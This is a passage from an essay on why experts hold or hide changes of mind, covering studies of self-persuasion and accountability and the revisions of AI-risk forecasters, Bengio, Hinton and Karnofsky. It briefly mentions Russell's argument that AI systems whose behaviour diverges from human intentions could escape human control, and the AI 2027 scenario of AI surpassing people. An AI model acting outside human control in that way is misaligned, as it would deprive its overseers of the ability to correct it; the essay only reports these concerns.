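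The effect of writing the essay did hold up, possibly because someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for a fee rise may find that some of them are good. Psychologists call this self-persuasion, and it requires neither discomfort nor an audience.

### "When Prophecy Fails"

The best-known story about commitment and belief is also in doubt. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucer. According to the book, the group made little effort to recruit until the prophecy failed, after which its committed members believed more firmly and began spreading the message. Participants in the AI debate have used the book too. The forum post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out that Yudkowsky's essay "Evaporative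 Cooling of Group Beliefs" relies on it.

For *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) went through Festinger's papers, including a newly unsealed box of the researchers' notes, and concluded that the book's central claims are false and that the researchers knew it. The group had been seeking recruits for months before the prophecy failed. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's main followers, sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers, and none printed it. Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. After the prophecy failed, the group broke up, and in 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically".

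The researchers had also interfered with the events they were observing. On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken, whom the group revered as "Brother Henry", pretended to be losing his faith and begged Laughead for help. Laughead told him that he could not afford to doubt. "I've cut every bridge," he said. "I've turned my back on the world." The speech sounds like ideal evidence for the power of commitment, but it followed a researcher's feigned plea for help. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened up and wrote the message that explained why there would be no flood.

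Kelly's case is strong on the recruiting and the interference but somewhat weaker on belief. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever formally recanted. Much of the evidence is that they and Martin stopped mentioning the prophecy, but people can stop mentioning something they still believe. Martin's remark to the magazine was hardly a concession, since she revised what she had expected without saying she had been wrong. All three went on believing in aliens and psychic messages. They seem to have quietly dropped a specific claim and kept their main position, a much more ordinary response to a failed prediction than the one the book describes.

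Studies of other groups also give little support to the original story. According to Kelly, a failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller and less convinced, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after their own prediction failed.

### Having to justify a position

Dissonance theory concerns pressure that people put on themselves. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested what happens when people also expect to answer to someone else. They asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and capital punishment. Some expected to explain their opinions afterwards in a recorded conversation with another participant, who might be a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Others expected no conversation, and the experimenters promised them complete anonymity.

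Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policies, and the other half rated the policies first. Coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1, while someone who felt torn between punishing terrible crimes and the danger of executing an innocent person scored 3. Higher scores went to people who worked out how such considerations fit together.

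| Whom the person expected to answer to | Complexity of thoughts before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People's thinking was most complex when they had not yet taken a position and didn't know what their listener wanted to hear. Tetlock and colleagues call this preemptive self-criticism, because people try to anticipate objections from any direction. Once people had taken a position, the prospect of having to justify it had the opposite effect and led to bolstering, which means producing new reasons for the position instead of re-examining it.

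When people had nobody to answer to, taking a position first made no difference to how complex their thinking was, and Tetlock and colleagues conclude that a private commitment was not enough to simplify it. A cruder measure in the same data did show a difference. Most participants were liberal, and those who expected no conversation listed an average of 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue if they had already given their ratings, compared with 1.75 if they hadn't, so they seem to have bolstered their views somewhat for their own benefit.

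It is unclear whether any of this changed what people believed. The experimenters had promised to keep the written thoughts confidential, so those thoughts are probably closer to private thinking than a speech would be. But people who expect an argument also have a practical reason to write down points they could use in it. Tetlock and colleagues accept that their results could be explained either by people convincing themselves or by people preparing to look good.

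People who wrote down their thoughts first shifted their ratings toward the views of the person they expected to meet. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers are more liberal, their ratings averaged 5.49 when they expected to meet a liberal, 4.80 when they expected to meet nobody, and 4.37 when they expected to meet a conservative. People who gave their ratings straight away hardly shifted them. Apparently they needed time to imagine the other person's point of view before they could adopt it.

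Barry Staw, who studied decisions in organisations, documented a similar problem called escalation of commitment, in which people put more resources into a failing course of action because they are responsible for it. In an experiment by Fox and Staw that Tetlock and colleagues describe, decision makers were most likely to put more into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board of directors. This measures what people do, which may differ from what they believe. A manager can keep funding a project they expect to fail because cancelling it would mean admitting the mistake now.

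Being answerable to others does not always make a belief harder to change. A National Academies review cites studies in which it made people's probability estimates more accurate and led them to pay more attention to evidence against their hypotheses, and others in which it made them more defensive and more attached to sunk costs. According to Tetlock and colleagues, the effect depends largely on whether the person has already taken a position.

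### Arguing for a side chosen by lot

The best evidence on belief itself comes from *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022), which surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating tournaments, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The organisers randomly assigned speakers to argue for or against a motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. The debaters answered questions after preparing but before the speeches began, and again after the hour-long debate.

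Each survey included factual claims that would help one side if they were true. For example, one motion expressed regret that the EU had introduced freedom of movement. A claim that helped the side in favour was that more than 35% of UK respondents to a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. The debaters said how likely they thought each claim was. To measure their confidence in the case separately from confidence in their own speaking, they also estimated the chance that the side in favour would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion. Accurate answers to these questions improved their chance of a cash prize, so debaters who misreported their beliefs out of loyalty to their side would expect to reduce that chance. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

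At the start of a debating tournament, the two sides held identical factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, before anyone had spoken, their beliefs were 7.2 percentage points apart, with each side favouring the claims that helped it. Their estimates of who would win the other debates were 5.9 points apart. Each of these gaps was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap in charitable giving was close to zero and may have been chance.

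The two sides still differed after an hour of hearing each other's arguments. The gap in their factual beliefs narrowed to about 5 points, while the gap in their confidence widened to about 8. The debaters had been listening, because they reported more arguments for the other side after the debate than before. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. More experienced and more successful debaters were less biased about the facts but just as biased in their confidence.

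These effects are only about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. I trust the smaller figure more because Schwardmann and colleagues preregistered their plan and used a much larger sample than most of those studies. They found that the bias came partly from preparation, when debaters think up more arguments for their own side and then don't allow for having looked harder for them.

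Everyone at a tournament knows that sides are assigned at random, so debaters don't look inconsistent when they argue against their own beliefs. The debaters wanted to win, but they had no reputation for holding a particular view to protect. They still came to believe their side a little more, even when they were rewarded for accurate answers. People who prepare for a debate on AI risk by collecting arguments for their own side could probably become more confident in the same way, even if they don't care about appearing consistent.

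### Experts with years of published work

The people who debate AI risk chose their sides, presumably in most cases because they found the arguments convincing. This makes an effect of commitment much harder to identify than it is when debaters are assigned sides by lottery. If those debaters come to favour the side they were given, the assignment is the cause. A researcher who has warned about AI for twenty years may still find the warnings convincing partly because of having made them publicly for so long, or simply because the arguments are good.

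The tournament effect is small compared with the widest disagreements about AI risk. If the average belief is around 55%, a gap of seven points means that the odds on one side are about 1.3 times the odds on the other. The odds given by a sceptic who puts AI catastrophe risk at 1% and a pessimist who puts it at 90% differ by a factor of about 900. Self-persuasion of the size seen in the tournament would explain almost none of that difference. Explaining all of it would take more than twenty such effects, each adding to the last.

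It is unclear whether the bias from arguing one side builds up over time. Tournament debaters get a new motion and a new side every round, while someone like Yudkowsky or Hanson has argued for much the same position since at least 2008. Years of looking for arguments on one side could plausibly produce a larger bias than 15 minutes of doing so. But experts also face critics and new evidence during those years, and the more experienced debaters were better at keeping their factual beliefs accurate. Most of the difference between the sceptic and the pessimist probably existed before either had an audience.

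Tetlock and colleagues' findings may apply more directly to experts on AI risk. The participants in the 1989 study had committed themselves only minutes earlier, on a questionnaire, and expected to face one stranger. An expert has a long public record to defend and thousands of readers who can look it up. If the pattern holds, experts will have done their most open-minded thinking about AI risk before they first went on record. It is less clear how much their thinking would suffer from bolstering. The participants had a few minutes to think about each issue, whereas an expert who gives only supporting arguments in a debate may have weighed the objections years before.

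People can still change a position after publishing it. Yudkowsky has openly revised part of his 2008 case, although his main position stayed the same. Holding firm can also be correct when the earlier judgment rests on better evidence than the new pressure does, as it did for the students in Deutsch and Gerard's study.

If commitment affects experts mainly through self-persuasion, many of them will have no private change of mind to hide, and they will answer an anonymous survey about as firmly as they speak in public. The self-described experts at the Harvard event gave anonymous answers that fit this pattern, but prior familiarity with the arguments would explain those answers equally well.

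## When does it pay to hide a change of mind, and do audiences punish admitting one?

Some experts who have argued one side for years change their minds, and then have to decide whether to say so. Economists have modelled this choice since at least the 1990s, usually using managers' investment decisions as the example. In their models, the audience can't directly observe how good someone's judgment is, so it looks for clues in what the person does, including whether they reverse themselves.

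### Why consistency looks like skill

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who repeatedly decides how much to invest in a project and wants to look like a fast learner. Early on, the manager overreacts to new information, because talented managers have good private information and act on it boldly, and less talented ones copy them. Later, the manager underreacts, leaving investments alone even when there is good reason to change them, because a large correction suggests that the earlier judgment was poor. The result doesn't require assuming that a bad reputation hurts more than a good one helps.

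If the model fits debates about AI risk, we would expect newcomers to exaggerate how much they have worked out for themselves, and people with long records to change their views too little. The long-standing participants in the recorded exchanges did change their views very little, but this may be because they had heard all the arguments years before.

Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, put a similar idea in a simpler form. Each person publicly picks red or blue, twice. Some people know for certain which colour is right for them, and pick it both times. The others rely on two private hints, one before each choice, and the second hint is at least as reliable as the first. If the hints conflict, an unsure person does best to switch colours, apart from any concern for reputation. But only unsure people ever have a reason to switch, so switching gives them away. They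 will stick with their first choice if

αβ ≥ 1 − 2l

where α is the share of people who know the answer, β is how much a person values a reputation for knowing it (counting the value of a right choice as 1), and l is the person's credence, after both hints, that the first choice was right.

Suppose that half of the people know the answer, the first hint is 60% reliable and the second is 70% reliable. Someone whose hints conflict now has a credence of 39% in their first choice. They will still stick with it if β is above about 0.43, meaning that they care at least a little less than half as much about reputation as about being right. If the second hint is 90% reliable, their credence falls to 14% and they will stick with their first choice only if β is above 1.43. In this model, people hide a slight change of mind much more readily than a large one, because sticking with a view they only slightly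 disbelieve reduces their chance of being right only a little.

Falk and Zimmermann add that people can be their own audience, because they remember what they did better than why they did it and may judge their own abilities from that record.

To test whether others value consistency, Falk and Zimmermann showed 64 participants two texts and asked how many times the letter "e" appeared in each. Everyone knew the number was the same in both. Another 32 participants each chose one of two estimators for a third task, and earned more if that person's answer was accurate. The only thing they knew about each candidate was how far apart the first two estimates were. Three quarters chose the more consistent candidate.

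The estimators seem to have expected this. Their two estimates differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a control group of 72 people who were not competing to be chosen. In the control group, more consistent people were also more accurate, so consistency was a reasonable guide to ability. Among the competitors, this link almost disappeared, presumably because poor estimators had made their answers match. The published version, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), emphasises that consistency is associated with skill, as in the control group, and that other people value it for that reason.

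In another experiment, 54 students estimated the number of peas in a bowl. Before answering, they all received a useful hint, the average guess of an earlier group. Those who had already given the experimenter an estimate relied less on the hint and earned less money. They may have wanted to avoid looking inconsistent, or stating their first guess may have made them trust it more.

### A worked case

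Suppose half of the experts on a yes-or-no question are skilled, and their first public judgments are right 90% of the time. The other half are less skilled, and their first judgments are right 60% of the time. Later, every expert privately learns the true answer. The audience sees only whether each expert sticks with the first judgment or reverses it.

If everyone is honest, experts reverse only when they were wrong at first. Of every 100 experts, 45 are skilled and right, 5 are skilled and wrong, 30 are less skilled and right, and 20 are less skilled and wrong. The audience can work out how likely an expert is to be skilled:

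| What the expert does | Share of experts | Chance that the expert is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Sticks, when everyone is honest | 75% | 45 ÷ 75 = 60% |
| Reverses, when everyone is honest | 25% | 5 ÷ 25 = 20% |
| Sticks, when everyone who was wrong conceals it | 100% | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% |

Let R be the value to an expert of the audience being certain they are skilled rather than certain they are not, and assume that intermediate reputations are worth a proportionate share of R. Let C be the burden of defending a view they now reject, which might include discomfort, extra effort and guilt about misleading people. An expert who was wrong and expects everyone else to be honest can gain 40 percentage points of reputation by sticking to their original view. If 0.4R is greater than C, that expert does better by hiding the change of mind, so not everyone will be honest.

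If all the experts who were wrong conceal it, the audience learns nothing from seeing an expert stick to an answer, and its estimate of each expert's chance of being skilled returns to 50%. Concealment doesn't improve the experts' average reputation, because those who were wrong gain 30 percentage points each, while those who were right lose 10 each and are three times as numerous. The audience is worse off because a quarter of the experts are now defending an answer they know is false, and nobody else can tell which ones.

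When all experts conceal their changes of mind, how much reputation one would lose by openly reversing depends on how the audience interprets the reversal. Falk and Zimmermann assume the audience would conclude that the expert is unskilled. The expert's reputation would then fall from 50% to zero, and concealment would last as long as 0.5R is greater than C. When C is between 0.4R and 0.5R, either honesty or concealment can persist, so two communities with the same incentives could end up with opposite habits. If the audience instead saw the lone reversal as a sign of confidence and thought no less of the expert, experts would have no reason to keep concealing.

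The calculation changes if the audience may also learn the truth. Suppose there is a probability d that it does so soon after the experts have spoken. It then knows who was wrong at first, whatever they say now, and gives all of them a 20% chance of being skilled. Concealing protects an expert's reputation only if the truth stays hidden, and exposure may bring a further penalty, P, for having defended a false answer. Starting from general honesty, concealment pays when

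0.4(1 − d)R > C + dP

If the truth has a 50% chance of coming out and there is no further penalty, the maximum gain from concealment falls from 0.4R to 0.2R. If the truth is certain to come out, concealment gains nothing. Timing also matters, because someone who isn't found out for twenty years may have enjoyed the better reputation for most of a career.

This makes overall estimates of AI catastrophe risk unusually easy to keep defending. Decades could pass without an event that shows whether an expert who said 5% or one who said 60% was closer. If the catastrophe happens, there may be no audience left to judge either of them. But readers can check forecasts with dates attached within a few years. If reputation stops people from conceding, we would expect them to be more open about changing their forecasts of AI progress than about changing their headline positions.

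The worked case also assumes that an expert who reverses was wrong at first, but sometimes the facts have changed. Suppose that for one question in five, the right answer flips between the two statements, so that experts who were right at first now have to reverse. If everyone is honest, the audience would then put the chance of being skilled at 57% for experts who keep their answer and 37% for those who reverse. This halves the penalty for reversing, from 40 percentage points to 20. People who announce a change of mind about AI therefore have a reason to attribute it to new systems, as Bengio did when he credited ChatGPT and GPT-4, though that explanation may also be true.

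### How people judge a scientist who admits a mistake

Psychologists have tested whether audiences think less of people who admit they were wrong. Many of their experiments concern failed replications, in which another team repeats a scientist's study and doesn't get the same result.

In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that a large replication had failed. Some imagined that theِ original finding was their own favourite, and predicted what other scientists would think of them. Others imagined that it was somebody else's, and said what they would think of that person. In half of each group's scenarios, the original scientist wrote online, "it looks like I was wrong about the effect". In the other half, the scientist still thought the effect was real. Ratings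 ran from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning a worse reputation.

| | Scientist admits being wrong | Scientist does not admit it |
|---|---|---|
| What respondents would think of someone else | 2.09 | 2.38 |
| What respondents expect others to think of them | 2.85 | 2.90 |

Admitting the mistake helped a little when respondents judged someone else. When they imagined themselves in that position, they expected a considerably worse reputation but thought admitting the mistake would make almost no difference to it. This fits poorly with the idea that scientists refuse to admit mistakes because they think doing so would harm them. Respondents' expectations about admitting a mistake differed clearly from their judgments of others on only one of four specific measures, suspicion of the scientist's other work.

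Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the damage a failed replication does to their reputations. But they compared how one group expected others to react with how another group said they themselves would react. The first group may have been too pessimistic about their colleagues, or the second may have described themselves as more forgiving than they are. Many respondents came through Twitter, where supporters of replication were probably overrepresented. A later paper, *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, accepts that researchers worry about their reputations and says that some studies suggest the worry may be well founded.

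It discusses a much larger study by Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*. They asked 4,786 American adults to rate a researcher who had published an interesting result, then rate the same researcher again after various later events. When a replication failed, ratings of the researcher's ability and ethics fell, particularly if the researcher criticised the replication. But if the researcher agreed that the original result might be wrong, both ratings rose above where they had started. The ethics rating rose more than it did after a successful replication.

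In another scenario, the researcher repeated the study and couldn't reproduce the result. Publishing this failure raised ratings of the researcher's ability by about a quarter of a standard deviation and ratings of their ethics by 0.44. Dismissing it lowered the ability ratings by 0.34 and the ethics ratings by 0.29. Ebersole and colleagues also surveyed 313 psychology researchers, who gave broadly similar answers.

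The same researchers showed that people may not be rewarded for the qualities others admire. When people compared a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results, they were more likely to call the first a better and more ethical scientist. But by wide margins, they expected the second to find it easier to get and keep a job. An expert on AI risk could similarly believe that everyone approves of admitting mistakes in principle, and still expect invitations and funding to go to people with a clear and constant message.

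These studies also leave out the situation in which concealment is most tempting, because respondents always knew about the evidence against the original finding. Even when the scientist dismissed a failed replication that nobody else had seen, respondents read about it in the survey. In the terms of the worked case, the truth had already come out, so sticking to the old view could only make the scientist look stubborn or dishonest. Disputes about AI catastrophe risk rarely reach that stage, since half the audience may think the debater's original view is still correct.

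Ebersole and colleagues say their scenarios didn't include rival camps defending or opposing a finding, and they suggest studying such disputes in later research. One camp might welcome an admission that the other resents.

### Doubt, silence and the opinion of onlookers

A person who has lost confidence in a view can also say nothing about it. One of the two experiments in *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) included this option. The 288 participants, mostly students, read an invented interview with a psychologist about one of his earlier studies, then rated him on scales from 1 to 6.

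| What he said about his earlier finding | Expertise | Integrity and benevolence | Credibility of his future findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had no doubts and saw it as definite | 4.56 | 4.23 | 3.63 |
| Nothing either way | 5.10 | 4.79 | 4.24 |
| He had some doubts and saw it as preliminary | 5.14 | 5.00 | 4.28 |

Admitting doubt did no detectable harm compared with saying nothing, but it didn't clearly help either. Denying any doubt lowered all three ratings. Someone who has stopped believing a claim would therefore have little to gain by announcing the change, and could just stop mentioning the claim, as Dorothy Martin and the Laugheads seem to have done after their prophecy failed. This is harder in a debate, where an opponent can ask directly. Silence may also be risky if people notice it, because Ebersole and colleagues' respondents strongly disapproved of a scientist who published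 a result and moved on without following it up.

How someone admits a mistake may also matter. In Altenmüller and colleagues' other experiment, the researcher doubted his old study in light of his "current methodological knowledge", which made the admission sound like a sign that he had improved. His expertise ratings did not suffer. Altenmüller and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a science blogger admitted overgeneralising some results. Readers thought the blogger had more integrity and better intentions, but less expertise. They apparently took the admission as evidence of lower skill, as the economists' models predict, but also of honesty, which those models leave out. Correcting a mistake seems to help even politicians, whom people generally distrust, though correcting a fact is a smaller step than changing sides.

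Fetterman and Sassenberg cite experiments from the 1970s by Cialdini and colleagues that come closer to a debate. In them, one person gave in to another during a brief argument. Onlookers thought less of the person who gave in, while the persuader thought better of that person. If this carries over to public debate, conceding a point may win the opponent's goodwill but lose some of the audience's. However, the people in those experiments gave in with little resistance, and an expert who concedes after an hour of hard argument may make a better impression.

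### Trust in people who stay the course

The strongest evidence that audiences penalise reversals comes from business decisions. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) studied how observers judge the escalation of commitment that Staw documented. In the study, 429 Americans read about a chief executive whose company had finished 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive paid to finish the product, and others that the executive abandoned it to limit the company's losses.

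Participants rated the executive who carried on about 0.4 standard deviations higher on both integrity and benevolence. The difference in perceived ability was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. Participants also thought this executive was funnier, so some of the effect may just be a general good impression.

A second experiment, with 602 people, used money to measure trust. Each participant learned what another player had decided in the same business scenario, then chose how much of a small bonus to send that player. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the other player could return some of it. Participants sent an average of 60% of their bonus to players who had chosen to carry on and 47% to players who had chosen to stop, although carrying on was the worse business decision.

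A third experiment suggests that this trust had some basis, since people who carried on later returned slightly more of the money, 35% compared with 31%. Participants were no more likely to carry on when they knew the other player would see their decision. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed how others would judge them, and act accordingly even in private. If that is right, making one decision private might not change it much, even for people whose habits came from caring about reputation.

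Umphres (2020) found that people who carried on after a prior investment seemed more competent, warm and confident to observers than those who stopped. The pattern reversed when there had been no investment, so the observers were rewarding consistency with an earlier choice rather than persistence in general.

Both sets of findings could apply to an expert on AI risk. The public might judge a university researcher who drops a prediction much as it judges a scientist who accepts a failed replication. But someone who has founded an organisation, raised money and persuaded others to change careers looks more like the chief executive. Supporters could agree that the new view is well argued and still feel let down. The worked case includes only a reputation for skill, so it would underestimate what such a person has to lose.

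All of these experiments used brief scenarios and strangers. None measured what happens to a well-known person who has taken one side for years and then changes position in front of people who care about the issue.

### The AI 2027 forecasts

A group of AI forecasters has repeatedly revised its published views since 2025, and the response to those revisions is a useful real case. On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become vastly more capable than people. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. The scenario reached its climax in 2027, which the group considered the most likely year, although their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of happening, were later.

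In January 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a history of those medians in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The forecasts are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the authors define as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Eli Lifland is another of the scenario's authors.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
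|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's largest revision came before any of these. His median moved from roughly 2070 in 2018, a date inferred from another of his forecasts, to about 2030 in November 2020. It then stayed between 2027 and 2030 for five years. Prendergast and Stole's model predicts large moves early and small ones later, but forecasters also have less room to bring a date forward when it is only a few years away. Lifland's median moved nearly thirty years between 2021 and April 2025, then back by four.

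Several news outlets presented the later dates as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project objected that some stories implied the authors had been confident about 2027, and that several compared the old most likely year with a new figure of a different kind. Some also attributed a forecast based on Lifland's assumptions to Kokotajlo. The project accepted part of the responsibility because it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. The title "AI 2027" probably added to the confusion. One reader thanked the project for the clarification, "especially given the headlines".

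The mistake was still being repeated months later. In October 2026, Voss reported on the website Auton AI News that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January (*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, 2026). According to the project's record, it had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 over the previous nine months. Voss set the supposed seven-year delay beside a survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. The revision, exaggerated to more than twice its real size, had become an argument against the people who made it.

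By then the forecasts had already changed direction. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure later raised to about 75%. In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median for AI that an AGI company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His reasons included faster growth in the length of coding tasks AI could complete, and how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again.

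The largest change came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that even in the most aggressive version of their August forecast, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November was less than 4%. They all now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They also discussed what might have been wrong with their forecasting model but reached no strong conclusions.

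The November revision was probably easier to announce than those of 2025, which the authors published even though they gave critics of *AI 2027* something to use against it. The November revision made the authors' warnings more urgent, and like Yudkowsky on GPT-3, they were admitting only that they hadn't gone far enough. Benjamin Todd made a similar admission in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and concluded eighteen months later that he had underestimated the rate of progress.

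They had good reason to revise their forecast openly. Readers would soon have seen that a forecast of 2027 was wrong, and people who present themselves as careful forecasters would lose more by ignoring new evidence than by changing a date. Moving the date also didn't require them to say that AI was less dangerous than they had thought. In January 2026, when their median dates were the latest they had given, they repeated that superintelligence might arrive soon and that people should prepare for it. Nobody seems to have measured whether the revisions raised or lowered readers' trust in them.

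## How have prominent figures changed position on AI risk, and what part did identity and community play?

The AI 2027 forecasters revised their predicted dates but kept their overall view. A few well-known people have changed their overall view of AI risk, and two have written at length about how it happened.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. They won it for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind current AI. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, August 2023) describes how he had come to doubt whether that work was good for humanity.

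Bengio had known the main argument for years. Around 2019 he read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of AI systems whose behaviour doesn't match human intentions. He writes that he understood this intellectually but still believed AI research was on a good course. He expected human-level AI to be decades to centuries away, and the systems in his own lab were too incompetent to seem threatening. He was glad that other people studied safety, but he carried on with his own research, "somehow looking the other way".

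When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its mastery of language impressed him more than its failures worried him, because he hadn't expected any system to achieve that so soon. GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its makers had probably just added computing power and data. His own research also gave him evidence that few others had, because he had spent more than two years working on a training method that he thought might supply the deliberate reasoning these systems lacked. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

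That March he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He told TIME that his response to ChatGPT had been "visceral". The magazine reported that he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust, so he seems to have signed before he had finished changing his mind.

Expecting human-level AI sooner can explain much of this change without any appeal to psychology. Suppose someone thinks that human-level AI, once built, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they see a 5% chance of anyone building it in the next 20 years, they should put the risk from AI built in that period at 1%. If they raise the 5% to 90%, the risk rises to 18%, even though their opinion of Russell's argument hasn't changed.

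Bengio thinks psychology mattered too. He says that accepting the danger meant questioning the value of his work and his sense of his own worth, and that people in this position tend to brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He adds that it is hard to accept having been wrong, both for oneself and "in the eyes of others". That phrase is his main reference to other people's opinions, and most of the essay is about self-image. If he is right about himself, he was about as unworried in private in 2019 as he was in public.

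The essay is still one man's recollection, written after he changed sides. Someone who now believes the danger is real may remember an ordinary scientific judgment as a blind spot. Many of his colleagues also thought human-level AI was far off, and not all of them had built their identities on it.

Bengio's change of position was misreported even though it is well documented. The BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and other outlets, including Fortune, repeated the claim. Bengio says he never told the BBC or anyone else that.

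### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton announced his change of mind more quickly, and left his job to do so. In November 2015 the New Yorker quoted him as expecting human-level AI no sooner than 2070. He was already pessimistic about control, remarking that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He continued his research because, he said, the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

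By spring 2023 he thought that AI might surpass people within 5 to 20 years, partly because of differences in hardware. As Bengio summarises the argument, people can convey only about 39 bits of information per second by speaking, whereas computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster. Even a digital system that used only the principles of human intelligence would therefore be more capable than a human.

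Hinton resigned from Google and made his concerns public at the start of May, weeks after Bengio had spoken out. He left so that he could speak openly about the risks, according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023). He was also 75 and had other reasons to retire, but his explanation is direct evidence that a job can affect what a prominent researcher says about AI risk. His job seems to have held him back for months at most.

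Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". This makes it less likely that one simply followed the other, or that a community already worried about AI recruited them both. But Hinton had been Bengio's mentor, and both were reacting to the same new systems, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between two strangers with separate evidence. LeCun had also seen those systems and did not change his mind.

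### Holden Karnofsky

Karnofsky took much longer to change his position and recorded more of the steps. He heard about Yudkowsky's ideas in 2007, the year he co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he published a long critique of Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute and now MIRI. He argued that future AI systems might work as "tools", which offer information for people to act on, rather than as "agents", which pursue goals of their own. He also counted it against the institute that so few experts had endorsed it. He guessed that computer scientists had strong counterarguments, probably related to his own point about tools, and hadn't bothered to publish them.

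In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. As he recalls in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he began to suspect that their colleagues had no such counterarguments. Some weren't interested, and others were reluctant to discuss the subject "for fear of appearing unserious to others".

The largest change followed the publication of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been arguing for years without much success. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, the book received much praise, Russell agreed that the problem was real, and the published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky. He also saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. He had assumed that strong counterarguments existed, but reports from a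 safety conference in early 2015 convinced him otherwise.

He already knew the case from MIRI, so he had few new arguments to respond to. His new evidence was how other people reacted to that case. In 2012 he had taken the experts' silence as informed disagreement, but some of it was probably embarrassment. Other people's concern for their reputations therefore seems to have delayed his change of mind.

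Karnofsky made the change public in stages. In June 2014 he wrote that the lack of work on AI risk was probably a mistake rather than a well-founded choice, and in early 2015 he said the conference had greatly changed his view. He gave the full account on 6 September 2016 in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), writing that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of funding work on AI risk. By then he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, which could fund such work.

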